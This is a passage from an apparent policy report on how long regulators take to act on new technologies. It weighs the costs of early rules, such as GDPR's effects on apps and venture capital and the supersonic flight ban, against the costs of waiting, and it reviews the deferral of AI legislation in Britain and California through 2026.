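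Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards. Those nine took 55 months on average, which means the other 49 averaged about 100. The timetables probably don't explain the whole difference, since Congress excused the agency from some procedures for at least three of the nine and may have chosen subjects that were easier to settle. Still, the result is consistent with the drone rules, which were late but arrived within a year of their deadlines.

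*Quantifying The Food and Drug Administration's Rulemaking Delays* (Hwang and colleagues, 2014) found that the FDA took an average of 7.3 years to make significant rules on medical products that took effect between 2000 and 2012. *FDA rulemaking process lacks transparency, efficiency* (Carollo) reports that there were 40 such rules, about a tenth of the agency's medical-product rules in the period. Rules with a cost-benefit analysis took longest. By the final version of a rule, the agency's estimates of its benefits had fallen by 15 percent and its estimates of the costs had risen by 25 percent. Rules that spent longer in White House review tended to end up less strict.

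OSHA and the FDA are slower than most agencies. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants faster rules, examined more than twenty years of federal data. It found that rules with large economic effects took an average of 2.4 years across government and 12.5 years at OSHA. The government-wide average was 4.4 years when the agency first published an early notice asking for comments, as the CFTC did with swaps. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that stories about a few stalled rules are misleading, that slow rulemaking is hardly a problem across government, and that agency officials have every incentive to regulate. Public Citizen's average supports Cato on the government as a whole, but the rule for workers exposed to silica dust took more than 19 years.

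All these averages leave out rules that agencies never finished, the same error as leaving out open cases. By 2012 OSHA had been working on silica since 1997, on beryllium since 2000 and on walking surfaces since 2003, and GAO's average includes none of the three. Even so, slow drafting cannot explain a median wait of 22 years. An agency can also move quickly if it wants a rule badly enough. The FDA proposed its laboratory-test rule in October 2023 and finished it seven months later. According to *Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics*, an overview for pathologists, the agency refused requests to extend the 60-day comment period, and many people saw the hurry as an attempt to keep the next Congress from reviewing the rule.

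### Few agencies schedule a second look

With planned adaptation, a regulator would not have to depend on outside events to prompt a review. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that practise it. Because they studied whether agencies revise existing rules, their result shows how often agencies keep a promise to review, not how often regulators return after choosing to wait.

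McCray and colleagues started with 32 initiatives reported as reviews of existing federal rules. Eleven came from a bar association report on a government-wide review that President George H. W. Bush ordered in 1992. Lawyers and officials suggested twelve more when asked, and the other nine were government-wide measures such as presidential orders. The researchers then checked whether each initiative had happened and had led to substantive changes. More than half failed that test. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and nobody could show that the reviews had been carried out.

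The rest had to combine a commitment to reconsider the policy with a way of collecting new evidence. Some agencies had changed rules without learning anything new about their effects, while others had collected evidence but left their rules as they were. The road-safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

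Five programmes, or 16 percent, passed: the EPA's limits on common air pollutants, air accident investigation by an independent board, monitoring of medicines after approval, and two sets of nutrition standards, one for people and one for animals. McCray and colleagues call the survey preliminary and expect a longer search to find more. Their starting list probably favoured programmes that had attracted notice, so the share among all rules is likely lower.

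The air pollution programme is the most complete example of regulators coming back to their rules. Since 1980 the EPA has had to review the science behind each limit every five years. For fine particles, Congress also paid for research aimed at the coming reviews. As the evidence pointed to smaller and smaller particles as the dangerous ones, the EPA moved its limits from visible soot to particles under 10 micrometres and then to those under 2.5. The agency missed the five-year schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it completed reviews for all six pollutants and changed many of the limits, tightening some and relaxing others.

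The European Commission also missed its review dates under the E-Commerce Directive, but nobody made it catch up. The EPA was made to catch up, probably because Americans could go to court over its schedule. A review date seems to work when someone outside the agency can enforce it.

None of the agencies in the strong examples asked for the arrangement. Congress required the EPA's reviews and gave the accident investigators their independence. Agency officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered new rules, and an agency that keeps changing its mind can look weak. Companies may also prefer a poor rule that stays the same to one that keeps changing. Without a duty to review old rules, agencies tend to leave them as they are. OSHA adopted about 200 industry standards in the early 1970s, and GAO found that the vast majority had never been updated, even though the machinery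 had changed.

### Earlier attempts to measure the lag

Very little research has measured how long governments take to respond to new technologies. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes written in 2013, distinguishes the delay in permitting a new technology from the lag in restricting one, and reports almost no data on either. The notes estimate three lags: more than five years for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second; more than six for self-driving cars; and about thirty for computer hacking. These are one person's estimates from news articles and legal histories. They count from when each technology became feasible, so they include both neglect and deliberate waiting. On the same measure, the lag for American aviation was 23 years, from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which airline and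 aircraft companies had asked for.

MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* has a similar weakness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked researcher Jonah Sinick to look at how governments had handled risks comparable to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities. Sinick covered a handful, including climate change, solar storms, smallpox and the 2008 financial crisis, some very briefly, and MIRI says the work supports no confident conclusions. The financial crisis gave the most reason for concern, partly because senior officials had dismissed Brooksley Born's warnings, but Sinick's account relied on one book. It also covers the same events as the swaps case, so it adds little independent evidence. Sinick's notes on the ozone layer may be more useful, because they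 suggest that governments acted surprisingly fast on that danger.

### When a crisis brings a rule, and when it does not

Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) note in *Recalibrating risk* that scholars constantly repeat the claim that disasters force regulators to act, but have hardly tested it. As counterexamples, they cite mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, which perhaps brought no significant new regulation, and the 1990 programme against acid rain, which Congress created without any crisis.

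*Policy Shock* collects ten case studies of how regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to much tighter standards. The editors wanted to study how rules change, so they mostly chose crises that regulators had responded to, and the book therefore can't show how often regulators act after a crisis. It does support keeping a permanent body of experts ready to investigate the next crisis, like the board that investigates air accidents.

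An agency that investigates industrial accidents can fail to get the rules it asks for. The US Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA for a rule on explosive dust in 2006. Two years later a sugar refinery near Savannah, Georgia, blew up and killed 14 workers, and in 2011 iron dust killed five more at another plant. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee in 2012 described the lack of a rule as a national embarrassment. OSHA took the subject off its agenda in 2017.

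Across the eleven deferrals, a binding rule followed four of the eight episodes of visible harm: the failed 911 calls, the trafficking on Backpage, AIG's collapse and the rise in youth vaping. No binding rule followed the other four. The FDA answered the Therac-25 deaths with a draft policy that it never finished. Congress banned new swaps rules a month after the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management. The FAA wrote no rule after the SpaceShipTwo crash, and FTX's failure set back the crypto bill that its founder had supported. Someone else might draw up a different list, since deciding what counts as a crisis takes judgement.

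Regulators that did respond to a crisis moved fast. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after AIG's rescue, and a judge set the deadline for e-cigarette applications ten months after the FDA's commissioner called youth vaping an epidemic. The SEC was faster still after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Five weeks later it published rules that halted trading in any large company's shares after a 10 percent move. It could act that quickly because exchanges already had circuit breakers for the whole market. Like the FCC, which already had 911 rules for mobile phones, it did not have to invent a remedy during the emergency.

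These figures can be used as estimates of r, the chance that the regulator acts once harm is evident, in the earlier example of a rule that costs 10. If r is one half, as the eight episodes suggest, waiting beats acting now only for harms of up to about 47. With the ten-year chance of 36 percent, the limit falls to about 42. If the regulator were certain to act, it would be 103. Both lower limits overstate the case for waiting, because the example assumes that only a quarter of the harm has happened when the regulator acts, and in six of the eleven deferrals the regulator had still not acted after twenty years.

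## What acting early has cost

The case for waiting also depends on what early rules cost. The earlier example used a cost of 10, with no explanation of how to measure it. Companies can add up what they spend on lawyers and equipment, but products that nobody launches because of a rule are much harder to count. The best attempts to measure these costs look at European data protection law, because economists can compare Europe with countries that have no such law.

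### Online advertising after 2002

In 2002, when banner advertising was only about eight years old, the European Union adopted a directive that limited how websites could track their visitors. Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, measured its effect using 9,596 banner campaigns and surveys of 3.3 million people. Each survey compared people randomly chosen to see a banner with people who had not seen it, and the banner's effect was the difference in how likely the two groups said they were to buy the product. After European countries put the directive into national law, that difference shrank by about 65 percent relative to other countries.

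Goldfarb and Tucker also found that the loss was largest on sites with general content, such as news, where the subject of a page gives advertisers few clues about the reader. Small, plain banners lost more than large or interactive ones. Europeans browsing sites outside Europe responded to banners much as before, so a change in European tastes probably does not explain the result.

Goldfarb and Tucker measured what people said they would buy, not what they bought. Less effective banner ads are a loss to the websites that sell the space, but a smaller one to society, because many advertisements only move customers from one seller to another.

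### Venture capital after the GDPR

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. The law gives people rights over their personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. The number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, according to INFORMS (2021), the professional society that published the study.

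The details suggest that the GDPR caused at least part of the fall. Businesses that relied heavily on data lost about 31 percent of their deals, and companies less than three years old lost about 30 percent. Investment in consumer businesses began to drop after the EU adopted the law, while investment in firms that sell to other businesses dropped only when enforcement began.

The size of the fall is less certain, because a relative drop can overstate what Europe lost. Suppose Europe and the United States each had 100 deals a month and the law moved 15 of Europe's to the United States. Europe would then have 85 and the United States 115, a relative fall of 26 percent, although Europe had lost only 15 percent of its deals and the total had not changed. Jia, Jin and Wagman found a similar gap between Europe and the rest of the world, so relocation could explain the whole fall only if the missing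 deals had spread widely. The effect was also strongest in the first six months of enforcement, and their data end after eleven months.

In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little, in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in relative terms. Established American investors also led fewer rounds. Young European firms may therefore have lost investors experienced at judging new ventures, as well as money.

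### The apps that left Google's store

The largest estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store quarterly from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps arrived fell by 47.2 percent.

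Some of the missing apps would probably have become popular. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. This suggests that developers couldn't predict success well enough for the law to discourage mainly apps that would have failed. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually cut the value that users get from the store by 32 percent.

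Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, in a critique from the University of Oxford (2022), blamed much of the disappearance of apps on Google. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. On 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared from the store in one day. Another half a million were gone by the end of April. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to remove a third of the world's apps.

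The critique seriously weakens the claim about departures but does less damage to the one about new apps. Janßen and colleagues report that arrivals also halved at Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect, and their 32 percent estimate depends on arrivals. The estimate still has a serious weakness, because the GDPR applies to any company that handles Europeans' data, which left almost no exempt apps to compare the others with. If the app business was slowing worldwide in 2018 for other reasons, the estimate would wrongly include that slowdown in the GDPR's effect.

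Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built. Although the survey missed developers who had gone out of business, it is good evidence that the law removed some products, but it doesn't support a figure as large as a third.

### Benefits and timing

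None of these studies puts a value on privacy. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out any privacy gain users do not notice. Apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, although this partly continued an earlier trend. Other researchers they cite found that websites used fewer outside trackers, but only temporarily.

Economists can measure some of the benefits of privacy. Bo Bian, Michaela Pagel, Devesh Raval and Huan Tang studied Apple's 2021 decision to make apps ask before tracking people. After the change, complaints of financial fraud fell more in American postcodes where more people had iPhones, by about 3 percent for every 10-point difference in iPhone share. This was a company policy, not a law, but the result suggests that a comparison counting only lost apps and deals leaves out a financial benefit.

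The studies also provide little evidence on whether Europe acted too early. The EU had adopted a general data protection law in 1995, and the app business was a decade old when the GDPR took effect in 2018. Jia, Janßen and their co-authors measured the cost of a strict rule. To find the cost of adopting it early, someone would have to compare the same rule adopted at two different dates, and no one has done so for data protection. Some of the cost may even have come from acting late, since developers who had built apps under looser rules had to rebuild or withdraw them, while those who started under the GDPR could design for it from the beginning.

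### When missing rules slow a product

Waiting for approval can also be expensive for innovators. In a 2017 article, the economist Ariel Dora Stern studied the highest-risk class of medical devices, such as heart valves and implanted defibrillators, which need the FDA's approval before sale. The first device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the devices that followed it. By a rough calculation, the delay added at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a device to market.

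Stern found that the novelty of a device's technology made little difference to how long the FDA took to approve it. Reviews became much faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, so a large part of the delay came from the lack of a standard. Small companies were less likely to be first with a new type of device, perhaps because they could least afford the wait.

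Stern's result is about products that the law forbids until a regulator approves them. It is weaker evidence about products that anyone may sell, though uncertainty hurts sellers of those products too, as crypto companies complained.

Regulators have tried to reduce this uncertainty with sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. (Acemoglu and Lensman use the word more broadly.) Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. It admits financial companies in groups, lets them test a product on a limited number of real customers, and advises each one on the law. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche found that firms that entered the sandbox then raised about 15 percent more capital than firms that had not, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half.

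Cornelli and co-authors compared early entrants with firms that entered later, which helps to separate the effect of the sandbox from the quality of the firms. But the authority still chose which firms to admit, and investors may have taken admission as a recommendation. The study also did not measure whether customers were better off. It does support early contact between companies and a regulator, which is possible before final rules exist. A sandbox produces evidence during the wait, unlike the FDA's long inaction on laboratory tests.

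### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Supporters of waiting also fear rules against dangers that turn out not to exist. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a book of case studies in which governments had ignored early warnings. Its editors asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collecting 88 from books, websites and interviews, mostly from authors who complain of excessive regulation.

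Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the activity did not pose that danger. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, and otherwise on national reviews or journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
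| Science still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government regulated it | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

Four of the 88 cases, or 4.5 percent, were false alarms, but the share among all precautionary rules may differ, because the list consists of cases that someone had already criticised, and critics tend to pick famous ones. A more useful estimate leaves out the 24 cases in the three categories that do not depend on whether the danger exists. Of the remaining 64, 28 were real risks, 4 were false alarms and 32 are undecided. False alarms would make up 6 percent of the 64 if every undecided danger turned out to be real, and 56 percent if none did.

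Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the study for using questionable criteria and for calling many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. Some of the verdicts do look generous to regulators. For example, the table lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA considers it safe for general use. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published their list so that others could try.

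Other verdicts have held up better than critics might have expected. In 1992 the FDA took most silicone breast implants off the market because of a suspected link with immune disease, which large studies then failed to confirm. Hansen and Tickner left the case undecided. The FDA has since linked some implants, including silicone ones, to a rare lymphoma, a different danger from the one it first feared.

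Hansen and Tickner also argue that false alarms may do only short-term harm because governments can catch them quickly. Their four cases give mixed support. Two were one-off programmes that ended within a year or so. In 1971 the US government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did not return in force. In 1976 it set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It stopped after vaccinating 40 million people, when doctors reported cases of a rare nerve disease among them. The programme cost more than $100 million, and lawsuits probably cost about as much again.

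The other two were standing restrictions, and they lasted much longer. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animal studies found harm, and approved no further uses of irradiation on food until 1983, two years after the World Health Organization found the method safe. Government economists later estimated that the benefits of irradiating food would be more than twice the costs. In 1977, Congress blocked a ban on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats, and required a warning label instead. It repealed the label in 2000, after scientists concluded that the mechanism that caused the cancer in rats did not apply to people. The label was a mistake that did little harm, and it gave companies a reason to develop other sweeteners.

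### A speed limit from 1973

A rule can also be far too strict even when the danger is real. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud bang, called a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of residents told interviewers they could not learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission, three years before Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, carried its first paying passengers.

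The reason for the ban was sound at the time. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), nobody could then monitor booms well or say how much boom the public would accept. The FAA said in 1973 that it did not object to speed itself and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. But because the rule limited speed rather than noise, a company with a quiet supersonic aircraft still could not have sold overland flights, so companies had little reason to design one.

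The FAA revisited its rules on supersonic aircraft several times without lifting the ban. In 1986 it asked for information about the aircraft's noise, and in 1990 it proposed limits for take-off and landing. It withdrew the proposal in 1994, saying it needed more research. Congress told the agency in 2018 to take the lead on supersonic policy. The FAA proposed new take-off and landing limits in 2020 but then shifted its effort to an international standard.

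A demonstration and a presidential order led the FAA to propose repealing the ban. On 10 February 2025 the company Boom Supersonic showed that it could keep a sonic boom from reaching the ground. It used a technique called Mach cutoff, in which a pilot flies only a little faster than sound, at a height where the layers of the atmosphere bend the shock wave back upwards. In June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The agency proposed the repeal on 2 July 2026, 53 years after adopting the rule, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026).

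Under the proposal, an operator could fly at any speed as long as the boom's pressure on the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, roughly a twentieth of what Concorde produced. The FAA would still have to set noise limits for take-off and landing before it could approve a new supersonic airliner. The president's order gives it until 6 June 2027 to finish the noise standards. The FAA decided not to wait for an international standard for quiet booms, which is not due until 2031.

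Nobody knows what the US ban on supersonic flight over land has cost. It may have cost very little in the first decades, because Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971 and Concorde never sold well even on ocean routes. The loss probably grew as the technology for quiet flight improved. The FAA expects its proposal to change the rule to save about $2.4 million in paperwork, but it gives no estimate for the flights passengers might have taken.

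The supersonic ban lasted more than five times as long as the ban on commercial drones, although both held back a product. Hobbyists could still fly drones during the commercial ban, and as drones became cheap and popular, more customers and manufacturers had reason to complain. The supersonic ban came before there was an industry and covered every civil aircraft, so for decades few companies had anything to gain from fighting it. An early ban may therefore become entrenched because it prevents the growth of the companies and customer base that would have opposed it.

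### Comparing early and late

Researchers seldom measure the costs of acting early and acting late in the same units. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* gives one reason. Preventive action usually has tangible, short-term costs that fall on identifiable people, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer, more widely spread and slower to appear. Investment fell within months of the GDPR, and economists could see the drop in databases of completed deals. The harm from a weak privacy rule might be a fraud several years later that nobody can trace to a particular app.

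The costs of acting early and acting late are hard to compare, even where both are visible. In these studies, the costs of acting early include missing deals, missing apps and months of review. In the case histories, the costs of acting late include a $182 billion commitment to AIG, customers' lost savings at FTX and millions of teenagers who used e-cigarettes. Comparing lost apps with teenage nicotine use requires putting a price on each, and most of the argument would then be about the prices. Economists can estimate the cost of a privacy law by comparing Europe with the United States, but when a harm spreads through every country at once, they have no unaffected country to compare with. For that reason alone, the published evidence probably covers the costs of acting more fully than the costs of waiting. The same bias affects the claim that light rules built the American internet industry,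 since the industry's growth is easier to see than the harm to people such as Matthew Herrick.

The evidence indicates that early rules setting conditions on a product impose costs, mostly on small and new companies, but that these costs are modest if the conditions are clear. Prohibitions are more dangerous, especially those that forbid a method instead of limiting the harm, because they remove the incentive to find a safer method. In 1973, a noise limit would have protected the public as well as the FAA's ban on civil supersonic flight over land did, and it would have given engineers a target, though the FAA could not yet have said what the limit should be.

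The cost of acting early also depends on whether anyone repeals a rule that proves unnecessary. In the earlier example, suppose that half of the rule's cost of 10 is running costs, which stop if the regulator soon repeals the rule. The technology is harmless with probability 0.7. If s is the chance of repeal in that case, acting now costs 10 − 0.7 × 5 × s, or 10 − 3.5s, on average. For a harm of 40, waiting costs 12 − 6.75r, where r is the chance that a regulator that waited acts once the harm is evident.

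If r is 36 percent, the ten-year return rate from the eleven deferrals, waiting costs 9.6, and acting now costs less if s, the chance that a bad rule is repealed, is above about 12 percent. If r is 50 percent, waiting costs 8.6, and s has to be above about 39 percent. With no chance of repeal, waiting costs less in both cases. A regulator that can credibly promise to drop a bad rule therefore has a much stronger case for acting early.

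Nobody has counted how often regulators keep a promise to revisit an early restriction. The saccharin label lasted 23 years and the supersonic ban 53, which suggests that regulators are slow, but both cases are famous because they lasted so long. OSHA's unrevised standards from the 1970s also suggest that regulators are slow, and they are a less selective sample. The drone rules and the EPA's revised air pollution limits show that agencies can loosen or adjust a restriction sooner when an industry presses for it or a court can enforce a review date.

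## Deferrals of AI rules since 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and governments soon had to weigh the drawbacks of early AI rules against the risks of waiting. Since then Britain, California, the US federal government, the European Union and Colorado have each put off some rules. All five decisions are consistent with the case record, but most are so recent that the length of the wait means little on its own. For now, what the regulators learned while waiting and what prompted them to act are more informative.

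### The first responses to ChatGPT

| Government | First binding action | Legal basis | Days after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order to OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, 30 March 2023 | EU data protection law (GDPR) | 120 |
| China | Interim rules on generative AI, published 13 July 2023 | Existing cybersecurity and data laws | 225 (258 until they took effect) |
| United States | Executive order, 30 October 2023 | Defense Production Act of 1950 | 334 |
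| European Union | AI Act, 13 June 2024 | New law | 561 (976 until its duties for general-purpose models applied) |

Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, had not informed the people concerned and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to opt out of training.

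China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and the final rules three months later. It adapted some requirements from its existing rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic images and voices. The final version was looser than the draft and exempted systems that the public cannot use.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

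The EU was slowest, although the European Commission had proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal set no duties for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them after ChatGPT's success and reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, 373 days after ChatGPT's release.

### Why existing powers were faster

A regulator that uses an existing power doesn't need legislators to pass a new law. Italy's authority already had investigators, legal definitions and the power to issue an urgent order, so it could act against one company. The legislators who wrote the AI Act first had to agree on what a general-purpose model was, which models were dangerous and who would supervise them. The FCC could also rely on existing powers with 911 calls, as could the SEC after the flash crash.

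European law also helped, because it forbids companies to process personal data without a legal basis. OpenAI therefore had to justify its use of the data and had a strong reason to settle quickly. A regulator that must first prove harm is in a much weaker position.

But an old power covers only the problem legislators wrote it to address. Italy's data protection authority could demand privacy notices, but it could not have required tests of whether AI models help with cyberattacks. Rules based on old powers can also be easy to undo. Biden's reporting requirement rested on an executive order, so the next president could revoke it without Congress.

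### Britain's promise to legislate later

Britain deferred AI legislation on 29 March 2023. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers wrote that they did not intend to legislate "initially", because rushing would risk "undue burdens on businesses". Existing regulators would instead apply five principles without legal force, including safety, fairness and accountability.

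The plan's second step was a legal duty on regulators to take account of the principles. Ministers expected to introduce it after a first period, "when parliamentary time allows", but would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the voluntary approach worked. This looks like planned adaptation, except that the plan had no date and nobody outside the government could enforce it.

The same department explained its reasons more fully in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the public consultation. It accepted that every country would eventually need binding AI rules, but made an option-value argument for waiting, saying that acting before the risks were properly understood would make it harder to adapt to new ones. It promised to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". It also made a case for future binding requirements on the few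 companies developing the most capable general-purpose systems.

Britain also set up an institution to study AI while it deferred rules, which the FDA did not do for laboratory tests or the CFTC for swaps. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more than 100 technical specialists who test leading models, according to the AI minister's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026).

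The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans, repeated the intention in vaguer terms. The government then repeatedly postponed the bill.

### Britain in the autumn of 2026

Ministers have since sent mixed signals. In early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). Later that month a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

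Kanishka Narayan, a minister, then told an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Narayan argued that the country lacked the necessary data centres and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, and would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) called the claim an overstatement. Owners of copied works can sue a developer for damages, but this does not amount to a ban on training. The law also does little about models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, where the leading models come from the United States and China.

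On 12 October Narayan announced plans for responding to serious harm caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. "We will legislate wherever necessary," the minister said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government was looking at ways to have companies report serious incidents and near misses. It also urged AI companies not to release systems they could not control. Wu recommends this kind of informal pressure for a changing industry, while Cortez warns that it can become a permanent substitute for rules.

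A week later the government added an AI clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals and power supplies and was already in the House of Lords. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that consultation and secondary legislation would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions if an essential service relies on the developers' models. Smith objects that the government introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it.

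That is a reasonable complaint about a broad power, but the speed came from using a bill that was already well advanced. The EU did the same when it added general-purpose models to the AI Act. A government without a suitable bill in progress would have had to start a new one.

The clause counts as a reopening because a government amendment is the parliamentary equivalent of a proposed rule. It came 3.6 years after the white paper. The case remains open because the clause covers developers only as suppliers to essential services, while the promised law was to cover the most powerful models regardless of their use.

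In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of powers to require access to models, require incident reports and halt a release. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee access before release or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Narayan had told Parliament that ministers spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to keep the institute's early access.

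On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the best models if it legislated alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain creates a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

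Ministers' reason for waiting has therefore changed. In 2023 they said they knew too little, a problem the institute has since reduced. In 2026 they said Britain depends too heavily on foreign models to act alone, which testing will not change. This form of entrenchment is unusual because the obstacle is a country's reliance on a product it does not make. That reliance grows as hospitals, companies and the government's own cyber defences adopt the models.

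The fear of losing access has some basis. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. But Britain had no AI statute, so its 7 percent must reflect other laws or business decisions. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better rough estimate of the effect of the EU's additional rules, and it is small. A law that companies saw as a threat to their main business might have a larger effect.

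### California's veto and its second attempt

California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have required them to keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire independent auditors every year and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms.

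Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the rules needed stronger evidence behind them. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Although the decision was not made by the legislature, it counts as a deferral because a veto is part of making law and Newsom promised to return to the subject.

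Newsom asked a group of experts for a report, which they published in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced a new bill without waiting for it. By early June the Senate had passed a first version, which protected whistleblowers. Wiener then added transparency rules in line with the experts' advice, and Newsom signed the bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047.

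Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

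The second bill left out the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the annual audits. A developer must now describe its precautions and follow what it has published, but the state does not decide whether those precautions are good enough. The experts had recommended independent assessment as well as transparency. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that California enacted another law, SB 813, in 2026. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models, so part of what Newsom rejected may be returning in a different form.

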